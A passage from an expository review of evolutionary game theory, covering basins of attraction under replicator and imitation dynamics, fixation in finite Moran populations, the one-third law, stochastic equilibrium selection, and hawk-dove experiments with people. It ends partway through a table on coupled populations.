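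Individuals in this model occasionally observe someone at random. Under one rule, they copy that person with a probability that increases linearly with the observed strategy's payoff, which gives the replicator equation with a speed that changes over time. Under the imitate-the-best rule, they copy that person only if their strategy has the highest payoff. When every strategy is present, this second rule follows the same paths as best-response dynamics, but at a different speed.

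Golman constructs a game with five types. Type 5 does extremely badly, and type 1 exploits it, so almost every population first moves towards type 1. Types 2, 3 and 4 are strict equilibria, and type 2 does well only if types 3 and 4 are very rare.

- Under imitate-the-best, types 3 and 4 shrink as fast as type 5. Type 2 then does best against type 1 and takes over.
- Under the replicator equation, type 5 is so bad that types 3 and 4 grow at first, which keeps type 2 down. Type 3 needs a much smaller share than type 4 to win the contest between them, and it takes over.
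- If individuals use each rule some of the time, types 3 and 4 shrink, but slowly enough to keep type 2 down. Type 4 earns more against type 1 than type 3 does, and this advantage now decides the outcome.

As the payoffs become more extreme, each of these outcomes occurs from almost every starting state. The third outcome occurs for any fixed mixture of the rules, even if individuals use one of them only 1% of the time.

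### Rivals that win only together

A type that beats each of its rivals separately can still lose to two of them together. In the next game, types 2 and 3 do slightly worse than type 1 except when they meet each other.

| | against type 1 | against type 2 | against type 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff to type 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Payoff to type 2 | −0.01 | −0.01 | 1 |
| Payoff to type 3 | −0.01 | 1 | −0.01 |

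Against type 2 or type 3 alone, type 1 always earns 0.01 more and takes over from any starting share, so its basin covers the whole segment. But if types 2 and 3 are both present in equal shares that total y, each earns 0.505y − 0.01. This is positive when y exceeds 2%, and the two types then drive type 1 out. Type 1's basin covers less than 0.1% of the triangle.

In *The Evolutionary Robustness of Forgiveness and Cooperation*, Dal Bó and Pujals (2018) construct a strategy for a repeated prisoner's dilemma that always cooperates with its own kind and beats each of two rivals from any starting share when only one rival is present. They prove that its basin can still be arbitrarily small when all three are present, because the rivals lose only narrowly to it and cooperate fully with each other. Ranking the strategies by pairwise comparison would not reveal how small the basin can be.

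Dal Bó and Pujals therefore ask which strategies have a uniformly large basin, meaning that they resist any combination of rivals whose total share is below some fixed level. The same level must apply for all sufficiently patient players and all sufficiently small error rates.

Grim, which cooperates until someone defects and then defects forever, fails this test against a single rival that is identical except that it forgives a mutual defection in the first round. The two behave differently only if both players defect by mistake in that round. The forgiving strategy then returns to cooperating with its own kind, while Grim gains very little by continuing to defect. As players become more patient and errors rarer, Grim's basin against this rival shrinks to zero.

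Always defecting also lacks a uniformly large basin, as does every strategy that ever stops forgiving. Win-stay-lose-shift, which repeats an action after a good payoff and changes it after a bad one, has a uniformly large basin under certain conditions.

### A guaranteed region around a vertex

The proof for win-stay-lose-shift relies on a general result about strict equilibria. Let type 1 be a strict equilibrium, and let dᵢ = a₁₁ − aᵢ₁ be what an individual of type i loses against it. If y is the combined share of all the rivals, the replicator equation gives

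dy/dt = −(1 − y)[Σ dᵢxᵢ − Σ mᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ], with mᵢⱼ = aᵢⱼ − a₁ⱼ + dᵢ,

where the sums run over rivals only. The first sum is what the rivals lose against type 1, and the second corrects for their encounters with one another. When the rivals are rare, the first sum is larger, because it is linear in their shares and the second is quadratic. The rivals' combined share then falls to zero.

Let K be the largest value of (mᵢⱼ + mⱼᵢ) / max(dᵢ, dⱼ) over all pairs of rivals, including each rival paired with itself. Dal Bó and Pujals prove that if K is positive, type 1 takes over whenever the rivals' combined share is below 1/K. If K is zero or negative, type 1 takes over from every state in which it is present. Each ratio involves only type 1 and at most two rivals, however many types the game has.

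The guarantee can fall well short of the true limit. In the game with two cooperating rivals, K = 202, so type 1 is guaranteed to win when the rivals' combined share is below 0.5%, although the true limit is about 2%. In the matching game with payoffs of 1, 2 and 3, type 3 is guaranteed to win when its rivals' combined share is up to 30%, although the true limit is 60%.

### A test for two populations

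Hirota gives a sufficient condition for a given starting state to lead to any chosen strict equilibrium. The condition applies to two populations with any number of types.

Let X be the log of the ratio of the target type's share to its most common rival's share in population 1, and let Y be the corresponding log in population 2. The value of Y limits how common the rival types in population 2 can be. This limit and the payoffs determine the target type's smallest possible payoff advantage in population 1, F(Y), so X must grow at a rate of at least F(Y). Likewise, Y must grow at a rate of at least G(X), the target type's smallest possible payoff advantage in population 2.

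The next step is to imagine that both quantities grow at exactly these minimum rates:

dX/dt = F(Y), dY/dt = G(X).

This system has only two variables and a conserved quantity like the one for two-by-two games. Hirota uses that quantity to define a number E that depends only on the starting state and the payoffs. If E is positive, the target type takes over in both populations. With two types in each population, the minimum rates are the actual rates, and in coordination games the test gives the exact basin.

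One example combines coordination with rock-paper-scissors. Two players who coordinate earn 2 each. The other three actions are Rock, Paper and Scissors, which earn 2 for a win, 1 for a draw and 0 for a loss when played against each other. If only one player coordinates, both earn 0. The target is coordination in both populations.

Suppose that 10% of population 1 and 96% of population 2 coordinate at the start. In population 2, coordinators earn 0.2, less than any other type, because they rarely meet another coordinator. Their share falls at first, but the test shows that coordination takes over. In population 1, X starts at −1.95 and grows at a rate of at least 1.74. In population 2, Y starts at 3.47 and falls at a rate of at most 1.5. Coordination is certain to grow in both populations once X and Y are both above log(3/2), or 0.41. Since E is about 1.18, X passes this level before Y can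 fall to it.

Coordination dies out if both populations start with the same share α of coordinators, α is below 1/3, and the rest of each population is split equally among the other three types.

To find out how much of a basin the test detects, Hirota generated 100 random games with at least one strict equilibrium for each number of types, and tried 2,000 starting states in each game. The test has adjustable constants, and the third column includes a state if any of 16 choices of these constants worked.

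| Types in each population | States that reached the target | States that the test certified | States with no clear outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 92.3% | 92.3% | 0% |
| 3 | 83.2% | 55.4% | 8.0% |
| 4 | 68.1% | 14.0% | 15.3% |
| 5 | 55.9% | 2.7% | 28.2% |
| 6 | 56.9% | 0.7% | 30.2% |

With three types, the test certifies two thirds of the basin, but with six it certifies only about 1%. The worst cases behind F and G become less realistic as types are added, because they assume that the most harmful rivals are all as common as Y allows.

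The test is still useful during a simulation, because every trajectory that converges to the target eventually enters the certified region. With four to six types, the median trajectory enters it in about 40% of the time it takes to reach a simpler region where the target gains steadily in both populations. One can then stop the simulation early and conclude that the trajectory will converge to the target, provided that the numerical errors up to that point are small enough.

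### Learning algorithms

The replicator equation also describes a single player who learns. In exponential-weights learning, or Hedge, the player chooses action i with probability xᵢ. After each round, the player multiplies each xᵢ by exp(επᵢ), where πᵢ is the payoff of action i and ε is a small step size, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

The rescaling cancels in a ratio, so each round changes log(xᵢ/xⱼ) by exactly ε(πᵢ − πⱼ). The replicator equation would produce the same change in a time ε if the payoffs stayed constant. The payoffs do change as the players learn, but only slightly in one round if ε is small. Many small steps therefore follow the continuous trajectory closely over any fixed period. Large steps can overshoot, as they do in models with separate generations.

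Hirota shows that the test also applies to exponential-weights learning, which converges to the target for all sufficiently small step sizes ε if E is positive. In the coordination example, the proof requires ε to be at most about 0.06. Hirota also simulated players who learn from the opponent's actual choice in each round, which adds noise. Out of 4,000 runs at each step size, 94.5% reached the target with ε = 1, 99.9% with ε = 0.2, and all with ε = 0.1 or less.

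Other algorithms follow other equations. In fictitious play, a player chooses the best response to the opponent's average past behaviour. Golman and Page note that this closely approximates best-response dynamics. In their three-type game, fictitious play therefore almost always leads to type 2. Two players who use exponential weights with small enough steps and start with the same probabilities almost always end up at type 1.

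Hofbauer and others showed in 2009 that the time-average of a replicator trajectory approximately follows best-response dynamics, with an error that vanishes over time. Golman points out that the two rules can still reach different equilibria, because even a small error can move a population into another basin.

### Estimating basins from a grid

When there is no formula for the size of a basin, researchers usually integrate the equation from many starting states and count how often each outcome occurs. Oishi, Cebrian and colleagues (2018) did this in *Iterated crowdsourcing dilemma game* for a game in which two firms repeatedly decide whether to crowdsource a task and whether to sabotage the other's crowdsourcing. For three competing strategies, their starting states were all 19,701 interior states whose shares are multiples of 1/200.

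If a few smooth curves separate the basins, a grid this fine gives the basins' areas to within about a percentage point, because only states close to a curve are likely to be in a different basin from most of the area around them. But the grid can miss a small basin. If the losses of 0.01 in the game with two cooperating rivals were only 0.001, type 1 would still be a strict equilibrium, but its basin would shrink to less than a hundred-thousandth of the triangle and contain none of the grid's states.

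With more types, the same spacing requires far more states, about 2.5 billion for six types. Random starting states avoid this problem because the accuracy of the estimated share depends on the sample size, not the number of types. But if none of 2,000 random states leads to a particular equilibrium, this shows only that its basin is probably smaller than 0.15% of the state space.

Hirota stopped the simulations at time 1,000, when 30% of the starting states with six types still had no clear outcome. Some of these populations may be slow to converge, and a longer run could show their outcome, but others may cycle forever.

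Basin sizes also depend on which types are included. Oishi and colleagues identified 4,096 strategies that respond to the opponent's last action, but they simulated only the two or three that were evolutionarily stable at the given payoffs, because simulating all of them together was not feasible. Their estimates therefore apply to populations without the other strategies. An ESS resists small invasions by any of those strategies, but its basin could be much smaller if several were present and did well against one another.

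## Finite populations: the probability and the time of fixation

Under the replicator equation, the starting state determines the outcome. In a finite population, births and deaths also depend on chance, so the population can leave a basin of attraction, and a type can die out even if it has a higher payoff than its rivals. We can still calculate how likely each type is to take over and how long that takes.

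### The Moran process

Taylor and colleagues introduced the usual model for games in finite populations by adapting Patrick Moran's model of genetic drift. The population always has N individuals. At each step, one individual reproduces, with a probability proportional to its fitness, and its offspring, which has the same type, replaces an individual chosen at random.

Let i be the number of type 1 individuals. Everyone plays against everyone else but not against themselves, so the average payoffs of types 1 and 2 are

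Fᵢ = [a(i − 1) + b(N − i)]/(N − 1), Gᵢ = [ci + d(N − i − 1)]/(N − 1).

Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues, in *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations*, set the fitness of the two types to

fᵢ = 1 − w + wFᵢ, gᵢ = 1 − w + wGᵢ.

The intensity of selection is w. At w = 0 the game has no effect on fitness, and at w = 1 fitness equals payoff. In the replicator equation w would change only the speed of the dynamics, but in a finite population it also changes the probability of fixation.

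Without mutation, a lost type never returns, and one type always takes over in the end. From any mixed state, there is some chance that the same type gains at every step until the other is gone. However small that chance is, such a run eventually happens if the types coexist for long enough.

To find the probability φᵢ that type 1 takes over from i individuals, ignore the steps at which i stays the same. At the other steps, i rises or falls by one, with probabilities in the ratio fᵢ : gᵢ. Since φᵢ is the average of φᵢ₊₁ and φᵢ₋₁ with these weights,

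φᵢ₊₁ − φᵢ = (gᵢ/fᵢ)(φᵢ − φᵢ₋₁).

Let qₖ be the product of the ratios g₁/f₁, …, gₖ/fₖ, with q₀ = 1. Each difference φₖ₊₁ − φₖ is then qₖφ₁, and all N differences add up to 1. A single newcomer of type 1 therefore has the fixation probability

ρ = φ₁ = 1/(q₀ + q₁ + … + qₖ), with k = N − 1.

If the types are equally fit, every qₖ is 1 and ρ = 1/N.

For small w and large N, the sums become integrals. Let h(x) be type 1's payoff advantage when its share is x. The probability of takeover from a share x is then approximately

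φ(x) = ∫₀ˣ exp(NwV(y)) dy / ∫₀¹ exp(NwV(y)) dy, with V(y) = −∫₀ʸ h(x) dx.

Chalub and Souza (2026), in *Dynamical compatibility for finite and infinite population models used in genetics*, call V the fitness potential. Under the replicator equation, a two-type population always moves toward lower V. A finite population can also move toward higher V, but the probability that V rises by H shrinks roughly like exp(−NwH).

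### The fate of a single newcomer

Suppose that fitness equals payoff and the population is large. As long as newcomers of type 1 are rare, they earn about b and the residents about d. If b > d, then qₖ is close to (d/b)ᵏ, the sum of these terms is close to b/(b − d), and the newcomer succeeds with probability

ρ = 1 − d/b.

Antal and Scheuring derive this limit in *Fixation of strategies for an evolutionary game in finite populations* for games in which type 1 does better at every share. A newcomer with a 10% advantage, say b = 1.1 and d = 1, has a 9.1% chance of taking over a very large population. Nearly all the risk of dying out comes at the beginning. Once the newcomer has 50 copies, that risk is below 1%.

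The newcomer's chance of fixation depends on the ratio of the payoffs, so adding 1 to every payoff lowers it to 4.8%, even though the replicator equation is unchanged.

In a coordination game a newcomer starts at a disadvantage, and its fixation probability falls exponentially with N. In the stag hunt with payoffs 4, 0, 3 and 3, the potential is V = 3x − 2x², where x is the share of stag hunters. V is 0 when everyone hunts hare, 9/8 at the threshold x = 3/4, and 1 when everyone hunts stag. To reach the threshold, hare hunters invading a population of stag hunters have to raise V by 1/8, while stag hunters invading a population of hare hunters have to raise it by 9/8. With N = 10,000 and w = 0.01, a single hare hunter takes over with a probability of about four in a billion, and a single stag hunter with a probability below 10⁻⁵⁰.

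Very small populations can behave differently from large ones even on average. Taylor and colleagues consider a game with a = 3.1, b = 1.02, c = 3 and d = 1. Under the replicator equation, type 1 takes over from every mixed state. In a finite population, however, a type 1 individual cannot meet itself, so it meets type 1 less often than a type 2 individual does. This puts type 1 at a disadvantage because both types earn more from meeting type 1. With 21 individuals or fewer, type 2 earns more in every mixed state. Type 1 earns more in every mixed state only when there are at least 102 individuals.

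### How long fixation takes

Antal and Scheuring count time in single steps, each with one birth and one death. Dividing the number of steps by N gives the time in generations, in which each individual reproduces once on average (Altrock and Traulsen, 2008, *Fixation times in evolutionary games under weak selection*). The table below gives the large-population results for a fixed intensity of selection.

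| Game | Chance of a single newcomer | Steps until it has taken over | Generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One type better at every share | Constant for the better type, exponentially small for the other | Order N log N | Order log N |
| Coordination | Exponentially small for both types | Order N log N | Order log N |
| Coexistence | Typically constant for one type, exponentially small for the other | Exponentially many | Exponentially many |
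| Neutral | 1/N | N(N − 1) | N − 1 |

The times are averages over the cases where the newcomer succeeds. The first row contains a logarithm because, under the replicator equation, the better type grows exponentially and its rival declines exponentially. For a constant advantage of 10%, Antal and Scheuring's formula gives about 21 log N generations, so fixation in a population ten times as large takes only about 48 more generations.

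Borderline games lie between these cases. If b = d and a > c, type 1 has no advantage when it is rare. A single newcomer of type 1 then takes over with a probability of order 1/√N, and when it does, the process lasts on the order of √N generations.

Takeovers in a coordination game almost never happen, but those that do are fast. Their speed follows from the fact that, in any two-type game, a takeover by a single type 1 individual takes the same average time as a takeover by a single type 2 individual. Antal and Scheuring prove this by running each history in which type 1 takes over backwards, which gives a history of the same duration in which type 2 takes over. The reversal multiplies the probability of every history by the same factor, so the distribution of durations stays the same. In the stag hunt, a takeover by stag hunters is therefore as fast, on average, as one by hare hunters.

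The result also explains why, as Altrock and Traulsen found, a constant payoff advantage has no first-order effect on the time of takeover under weak selection. Reversing the sign of the advantage is the same as exchanging the types, which leaves the time unchanged, so the time cannot have a term proportional to the advantage. To first order, the time depends only on how the advantage changes with the share. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 3, 0, 5 and 1, defectors have a smaller advantage when they are common. Under weak selection, a defector that takes over a population of cooperators therefore needs slightly longer than a neutral newcomer would, even though defectors have a higher payoff in every state.

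Most newcomers disappear quickly. In a population of 1,000, a neutral newcomer either takes over or dies out after 7.5 generations on average, but the one in a thousand that takes over needs 999 generations on average.

### The one-third law

Nowak and colleagues compare a newcomer's fixation probability, ρ, with the neutral value 1/N. They say selection favours the newcomer's type replacing the residents' if ρ > 1/N. This condition has a simple form under weak selection (small Nw).

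Let hᵢ = Fᵢ − Gᵢ. For small w, the ratio gᵢ/fᵢ is about 1 − whᵢ, so qₖ is about 1 − w(h₁ + … + hₖ). Each hᵢ appears in N − i of these terms, and the sum of all the qₖ is about

N − w Σ (N − i)hᵢ, where i runs from 1 to N − 1.

The newcomer therefore beats the neutral chance when Σ (N − i)hᵢ is positive. In a large population the weights are proportional to 1 − x, and the weighted average of x is

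∫₀¹ x(1 − x) dx / ∫₀¹ (1 − x) dx = (1/6)/(1/2) = 1/3.

Because the payoff advantage is linear in x, its weighted average is its value at x = 1/3. Selection favours the newcomer if its type earns more than the residents when it makes up a third of the population. In a coordination game, the residents' basin must therefore be smaller than 1/3.

For any N, the exact condition under weak selection is

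a(N − 2) + b(2N − 1) > c(N + 1) + d(2N − 4).

In the stag hunt, the basin of stag hunting is 1/4, so selection favours a single hare hunter among stag hunters. The basin of hare hunting is 3/4, so selection opposes a single stag hunter among hare hunters. The exact condition gives the same results for every population size. With N = 100 and w = 0.001, a single hare hunter is about 2% more likely than a neutral newcomer to take over, and a single stag hunter is about 8% less likely. Stag hunting is an ESS, but it fails the stricter test that Nowak and colleagues propose for finite populations. That test requires selection to oppose both the initial spread of a newcomer and its takeover.

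*The one-third law of evolutionary dynamics* (Ohtsuki, Bordalo and Nowak, 2007) explains where the weights come from. Most invasions end early, so the population spends more of an invasion in states with few newcomers. If one counts only the steps that change the population, the average number of visits to the state with i newcomers is proportional to N − i. Over a whole invasion, individuals of both types therefore meet residents twice as often as they meet newcomers, so the relevant payoffs are (a + 2b)/3 and (c + 2d)/3.

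The same weights work for nonlinear payoffs, and the condition becomes ∫(1 − x)h(x) dx > 0. In the public goods game with groups of three, two contributors needed and a cost of 3, the advantage of contributing is 16x(1 − x) − 3. The integral is −1/6, so selection opposes a single contributor. Under the replicator equation, however, contributors persist once they exceed a quarter of the population.

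Nowak and colleagues used the one-third law to explain how cooperation can start. In their repeated prisoner's dilemma, a single Tit for Tat player among unconditional defectors is initially at a disadvantage. In a large population, weak selection still favours its takeover if games last more than three rounds on average. The threshold rises to 6.75 rounds in a population of four and 10.5 in a population of three, because a player who helps an opponent in a small population helps a large share of its competitors.

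Evaluating the integral for φ shows that a hare hunter among many stag hunters has an advantage over a neutral newcomer of at most about 19%, reached when Nw is near 2.5. The advantage disappears when Nw exceeds about 6.6, because the population then rarely reaches the threshold. Ohtsuki and colleagues find that for selection to favor a newcomer, its basin must exceed 2/3 when Nw is very small, and the required size approaches 1 as Nw grows. For a given w, selection therefore opposes the newcomer once the population is large enough.

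The law holds for several other models with constant population size, including one in which individuals compare payoffs in pairs. *Fixation probabilities in populations under demographic fluctuations* suggests that it may fail when the population size fluctuates.

### When the process and the equation agree

Chalub and Souza ask when the Moran process has the same long-term behaviour as the replicator equation. They let the population size N grow and the selection strength w shrink, but w shrinks more slowly than 1/N, so Nw tends to infinity. Over a fixed period the process then follows the equation more and more closely, but its final outcome need not match the equation's.

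The two models are called compatible if the limit of a trajectory determines the limiting fixation probability, and vice versa. A trajectory that ends at a vertex must correspond to a probability of 0 or 1, and one that ends at a mixed state to a probability strictly between 0 and 1. For mixed states, this probability cannot decrease as the share of type 1 increases.

Games in which one type does better at every share pass this test. So do coordination games, where the fixation probability tends to 0 if the starting share is below the threshold, 1 if it is above and 1/2 if it is exactly on it. Coexistence games pass only if the two types have equal shares in the mixed state.

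Compatibility fails, for example, in the hawk-dove game with x* = 1/4. With x as the share of Hawks, the potential is V = 2x² − x, which is −1/8 at the mixed state, 0 when everyone is a Dove and 1 when everyone is a Hawk. Starting from the mixed state, the potential must rise by only 1/8 for the population to lose the Hawks, but by 9/8 for it to lose the Doves. As Nw grows, the fixation probability of Hawks therefore tends to 0 from any fixed starting x below 1, whereas compatibility requires a limit strictly between 0 and 1.

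An even split is an exception, because the two climbs are then equally high and each type wins with probability 1/2. But a slight change in the payoffs makes one climb lower, and for large enough N the outcome is again almost certain. Stronger selection can also make the chances unequal. In the food example, Hawks and Doves coexist at an even split, but if fitness equals payoff, then by Antal and Scheuring's formula the Hawks' chance of winning in the end shrinks roughly like (3/4)ᴺ.

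Games with more than two players can restore compatibility at other mixed states. For a stable mixture at 1/4, Chalub and Souza's bounds require groups of at least four players, and four are enough. The required group size grows without limit as the mixture approaches a vertex.

### Two senses of coexistence

Coexistence can mean that both types persist for a very long time, or that neither is certain to take over in the end. The next table compares these two meanings for large N and large Nw.

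| Game | Under the equation | Final winner in a finite population | Generations until then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk-dove with x* = 1/4 | Settles at x* | Doves, almost surely | Exponentially many |
| Coexistence with x* = 1/2 | Settles at x* | Either type, with probability 1/2 | Exponentially many |
| Neutral | Stays where it is | Either type, with probability equal to its initial share | Order N |
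| Coordination | Reaches the vertex on its side of the threshold | The same type, almost surely | Order log N |

With N = 10,000 and w = 0.01, the hawk-dove mixture lasts about 19 million generations on average, although the chance that Hawks eventually win is below 10⁻⁴⁰. A neutral population with the same starting shares loses one type after about 5,600 generations. The hawk-dove mixture therefore coexists only in the first sense, and the neutral population only in the second.

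Chalub and Souza suspect that exponentially long persistence may be confined to balanced games. As evidence, they calculate that in a population of 100, the mixture breaks down most slowly when x* is near 1/2. But one would expect the same if all these mixtures lasted exponentially long, because a mixture near 1/2 is far from both vertices. Antal and Scheuring's formula gives exponentially long times for every coexistence game.

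Chalub and Souza also suggest that their result may help explain Lewontin's paradox, the observation that large populations have much less genetic diversity than neutral theory predicts. This is unlikely for mixtures like hawk-dove, because selection makes them last far longer than they would under drift alone.

Mutation makes the final winner even less important. Suppose one offspring in a million differs in type from its parent. In the hawk-dove population above, once everyone is a Dove, a mutant Hawk appears about every 100 generations and has a 1% chance of establishing itself. The mixture returns after roughly 10,000 generations and then lasts another 19 million, so both types would be present more than 99.9% of the time.

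The final outcome also depends on how individuals reproduce and die. *Deterministic evolutionary game dynamics in finite populations* (Altrock and Traulsen, 2009) studies a process in which fitter individuals are both more likely to reproduce and less likely to die. In the limit of strong selection, chance plays no role except at exact ties. In a coordination game, the side of the threshold on which the population starts then determines which type takes over. In a coexistence game, neither type ever takes over, even in a small population.

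In rock-paper-scissors, population size can reverse the direction of the spiral. Claussen and Traulsen (2008), in *Cyclic dominance and biodiversity in well-mixed populations*, set the gain from a win to 1 and the loss from a defeat to s < 1, so that the replicator equation predicts an inward spiral. They calculate the average change in the product of the three shares over all states. Selection increases it by an amount proportional to w(1 − s)/N, and chance reduces it by an amount proportional to 1/N². If individuals compare payoffs in pairs, the two balance at

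N = 21/[w(1 − s)].

With s = 0.8 and w = 0.45, populations of fewer than about 233 individuals move on average towards the boundary, where types die out. The calculation gives every state equal weight, so it does not show how long the three types persist from a particular starting state.

### Rare mutation and the choice between equilibria

Without mutation, the stag hunt ends when one type has taken over. Rare mutations occasionally switch the population between all-stag and all-hare, so we can ask which state it is in most of the time.

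Suppose that mutation in the Moran process is equally likely in both directions and so rare that each invasion ends before the next mutant appears. The ratio of the time with everyone of type 1 to the time with everyone of type 2 then equals the ratio of the two types' fixation probabilities. Taylor and colleagues show that this ratio is the product of fᵢ/gᵢ over all mixed states. Under weak selection it is approximately exp(Nwh(½)), because the average of a linear advantage over the whole segment is its value at the midpoint. The population therefore spends more time with the risk-dominant type. In the stag hunt, hare hunters earn 1 more than stag hunters at the midpoint, so with Nw = 3 the population spends about 20 times as long with everyone hunting hare as with everyone hunting stag.

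This comparison uses a threshold of one half, while the one-third law uses one third. If a type's threshold lies between these values, selection opposes a single newcomer of either type, but the population still spends more time with the risk-dominant type.

In 1993, Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob, and separately Peyton Young, obtained risk dominance from a different kind of model. As Binmore and Samuelson describe it in *Muddling Through* (1994), individuals normally choose a best response, given what they know about the others' behaviour, but each has a small probability ε of mutating, which means switching to another strategy. The population leaves an equilibrium only when enough mutations happen at once to cross the threshold.

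Suppose that 20 individuals play the stag hunt and all switch each period to the type that earned more. Five simultaneous mutations are enough to make hare the better choice when everyone hunts stag, but 16 are needed to make stag better when everyone hunts hare. If ε is the mutation probability, these events have probabilities of order ε⁵ and ε¹⁶, so as ε tends to 0, the population spends almost all its time hunting hare. In any two-type coordination game, the equilibrium with the smaller basin takes fewer mutations to leave, apart from rounding in small populations, so the population spends almost all its time at the one with the larger basin, which is the risk-dominant equilibrium.

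Switching between stag and hare can take a very long time. In a population of 20 with ε = 1%, the five or more simultaneous mutations needed to leave stag occur about once in 730,000 periods, and the 16 needed to return occur about once in 10²⁸. With 100 individuals, leaving stag takes 25 simultaneous mutations and about 10²⁷ periods. A population of that size that starts at stag would stay there for any realistic length of time, although in theory it spends almost all of the long run at hare.

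Binmore and Samuelson distinguish the long run, in which a population reaches an equilibrium that depends on where it started, from the "ultralong run", in which random shocks move it repeatedly between equilibria. The replicator equation approximates their model in the long run but not in the ultralong run. The long run applies when population size is taken to infinity before time, so that the population never leaves the basin of attraction where it started. Taking the limits in the opposite order gives the ultralong run, where the starting state no longer matters.

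### What changes the selected equilibrium

Intermediate rest points can shorten the time to fixation. *Symbiosis emergence and abandonment in nature* (Levin and Loch-Temzelides, 2025) models plants that either exchange carbon for nutrients with fungi or don't. The exchange is beneficial only if enough plants take part, and over a range of participation levels both strategies have the same payoff. Within this range, selection doesn't reverse a mutation, so mutations can accumulate one at a time.

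Suppose there are 100 plants and the neutral range runs from 20 to 60 participants. Establishing the symbiosis then requires 20 simultaneous mutations, followed by single mutations, and abandoning it requires 40, so the plants spend most of their time in symbiosis. If the range runs from 40 to 80, establishing it requires 40 and abandoning it requires 20, so the plants spend most of their time without it, even though full symbiosis gives all of them the highest payoff.

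Noise in learning can change which equilibrium is selected, as well as how long the population takes to reach it. In Binmore and Samuelson's model, an individual who reconsiders a strategy compares its payoff, which includes a random shock, with a fixed aspiration level. If the payoff falls short, the individual abandons the strategy and usually imitates someone chosen at random. A single mutation is then enough to start a transition between equilibria, because bad shocks can lead the rest of the population to abandon the old strategy and imitate the new one.

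For example, suppose that stag hunters earn 4 with another stag hunter and nothing otherwise, and that hare hunters always earn 2.2. Hare is risk-dominant, because stag hunters average only 2 at an even split. Let the probability of abandoning a strategy be proportional to 4.1 minus its average payoff. When x is the share of stag hunters, the population gains and loses stag hunters in the ratio 1.9 : (4.1 − 4x). With very rare mutation and a large population, the equilibrium with the larger share of the time depends on the average log of this ratio,

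log 1.9 − ∫₀¹ log(4.1 − 4x) dx ≈ 0.642 − 0.504 = 0.138.

This is positive, so the population spends most of its time at stag, the payoff-dominant equilibrium. With 100 individuals, the ratio of the two times is about a million to one. The stag equilibrium is very hard to leave because stag hunters who nearly always meet other stag hunters almost never give up hunting stag. The time to move from hare to stag still grows exponentially with the population size N, roughly like exp(0.24N), but under best responses with ε = 1% it would grow faster, roughly like exp(1.85N).

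Binmore and Samuelson also ask which learning rules would survive if the rules competed with each other. They find that under some conditions the evolutionarily stable rules in their model again select the risk-dominant equilibrium, but under others the disagreement remains.

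## Experiments with people, microbes and cells

Many other rules of adaptation share most of the replicator equation's predictions. In a one-population game with two types, all rules under which the type with the higher payoff grows lead to the same outcome from the same starting share, so they differ only in the speed of change. With three types, they can also differ in the basins of attraction and the sizes of the cycles they predict. Most laboratory results are therefore evidence for or against the whole family of rules, and only a few test the replicator equation itself.

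### Hawks and Doves in one population and two

According to the theory, Hawks and Doves coexist within one population but specialise when two populations meet only each other. Oprea, Henwood and Friedman (2011), in *Separating the Hawks from the Doves*, tested both predictions on the same people. They ran eight sessions with 94 students in total, twelve in each session except one with ten. The payoffs were

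| | against a Hawk | against a Dove |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff to a Hawk | 0 | 15 |
| Payoff to a Dove | 3 | 9 |

This is the hawk-dove game with a prize of 12, an injury cost of 18 and 3 added to every payoff, so Hawks make up two thirds of the population in the mixed state.

Each session had 20 periods of two minutes. The computer gave everyone a random starting action, and people could then switch as often as they liked. At every moment they earned the average payoff against their current opponents. In ten consecutive periods each person faced everyone else in the session, and in the other ten each half of the group faced only the other half. The screen looked the same in both arrangements, and nobody knew which was in force.

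In one population, the share of Hawks reached two thirds within seconds and stayed close to that level. People earned about 55% of the highest possible total, almost exactly the predicted five ninths. Most of them seem to have specialised in either Hawk or Dove instead of randomising between the two.

With two populations, the shares of Hawks moved apart until they differed by about 60 percentage points at the end of a period. The predicted difference was 100. When the same two groups played as one population, their shares differed by only 23 points, and chance alone would produce about 21. Typically one person in the Hawk population still played Dove, and one or two in the Dove population still played Hawk. Earnings rose to 77% of the maximum but became much less equal, because a Dove facing only Hawks earns 3 while its opponents earn 15.

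Earlier experiments had found much less specialisation. Oprea and colleagues cite Friedman's 1996 work, in which people chose simultaneously for 10 to 16 rounds. The two populations stayed within two players of the mixed state in 81% of cases and came within one player of full specialisation in only 14%. In Oprea and colleagues' experiment, two minutes of continuous choice gave people far more opportunities to react.

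These results support any rule under which the action with the higher payoff spreads. The starting states could have provided a more specific test of the replicator equation. Under that equation, the separatrix is the diagonal, where both populations have the same share of Hawks, so the population that starts with more Hawks should become the Hawk population. If the two populations can react at different speeds, the starting state determines the outcome only when one Hawk share is above two thirds and the other is below it. Of the 72 periods that could be compared with an earlier two-population period, 58 started with unequal Hawk shares.

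The two starting shares had a clear effect only when they were on opposite sides of two thirds. When such a start favoured the population that had ended the previous period as Hawks, that population won again about 90% of the time. When it favoured the other population, each won about equally often. From all other starts, the previous winner usually won again, whichever side of the diagonal the start was on.

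This is ambiguous evidence against the replicator equation. The diagonal is the separatrix for any deterministic rule that treats both populations alike, because populations that start with equal shares keep equal shares and no trajectory can cross the diagonal. With six people in each population, one person switching can also move the state across it. The influence of the previous period is a more serious problem, because in the replicator equation the future depends only on the current shares. That influence may arise because people remember who won, or because one population contains more aggressive players.

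At the start of the two-population periods, the overall share of Hawks jumped to two thirds or higher before it fell, and the jump was larger in later periods. Oprea and colleagues suggest that people were briefly fighting over which side would have to give way.

### Between one population and two

Benndorf, Martinez-Martinez and Normann (2016), in *Equilibrium Selection with Coupled Populations in Hawk-Dove Games*, used the same payoffs but let people meet both populations at once. A fraction κ of each person's payoff came from the other population and the rest from their own. If x and y are the two shares of Hawks, the replicator equation becomes

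dx/dt = ½x(1 − x)[12 − 18((1 − κ)x + κy)],

with x and y exchanged for the second population. At κ = 0 the populations are separate, and at κ = 1 they meet only each other.

If a disturbance near the mixed state moves both shares equally, it shrinks at rate 2. If it moves them apart, it changes at rate 2(2κ − 1), so it shrinks when κ is below 1/2 and grows when κ is above 1/2. Between κ = 1/2 and κ = 2/3, a new kind of stable state exists, in which one population is all Hawks and the other is mixed. At κ = 0.6, one sixth of the mixed population are Hawks.

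In Düsseldorf, 144 students took part in six sessions, each with two populations of twelve people. Each session tested all six values of κ for 210 seconds each, in a different order from the other sessions, and the computer formed new populations for each value. The table compares the predicted difference between the two populations' Hawk shares with the average observed difference over the last minute.

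| κ | Predicted Hawk shares | Predicted difference | Observed difference |
|---|---|---|---|
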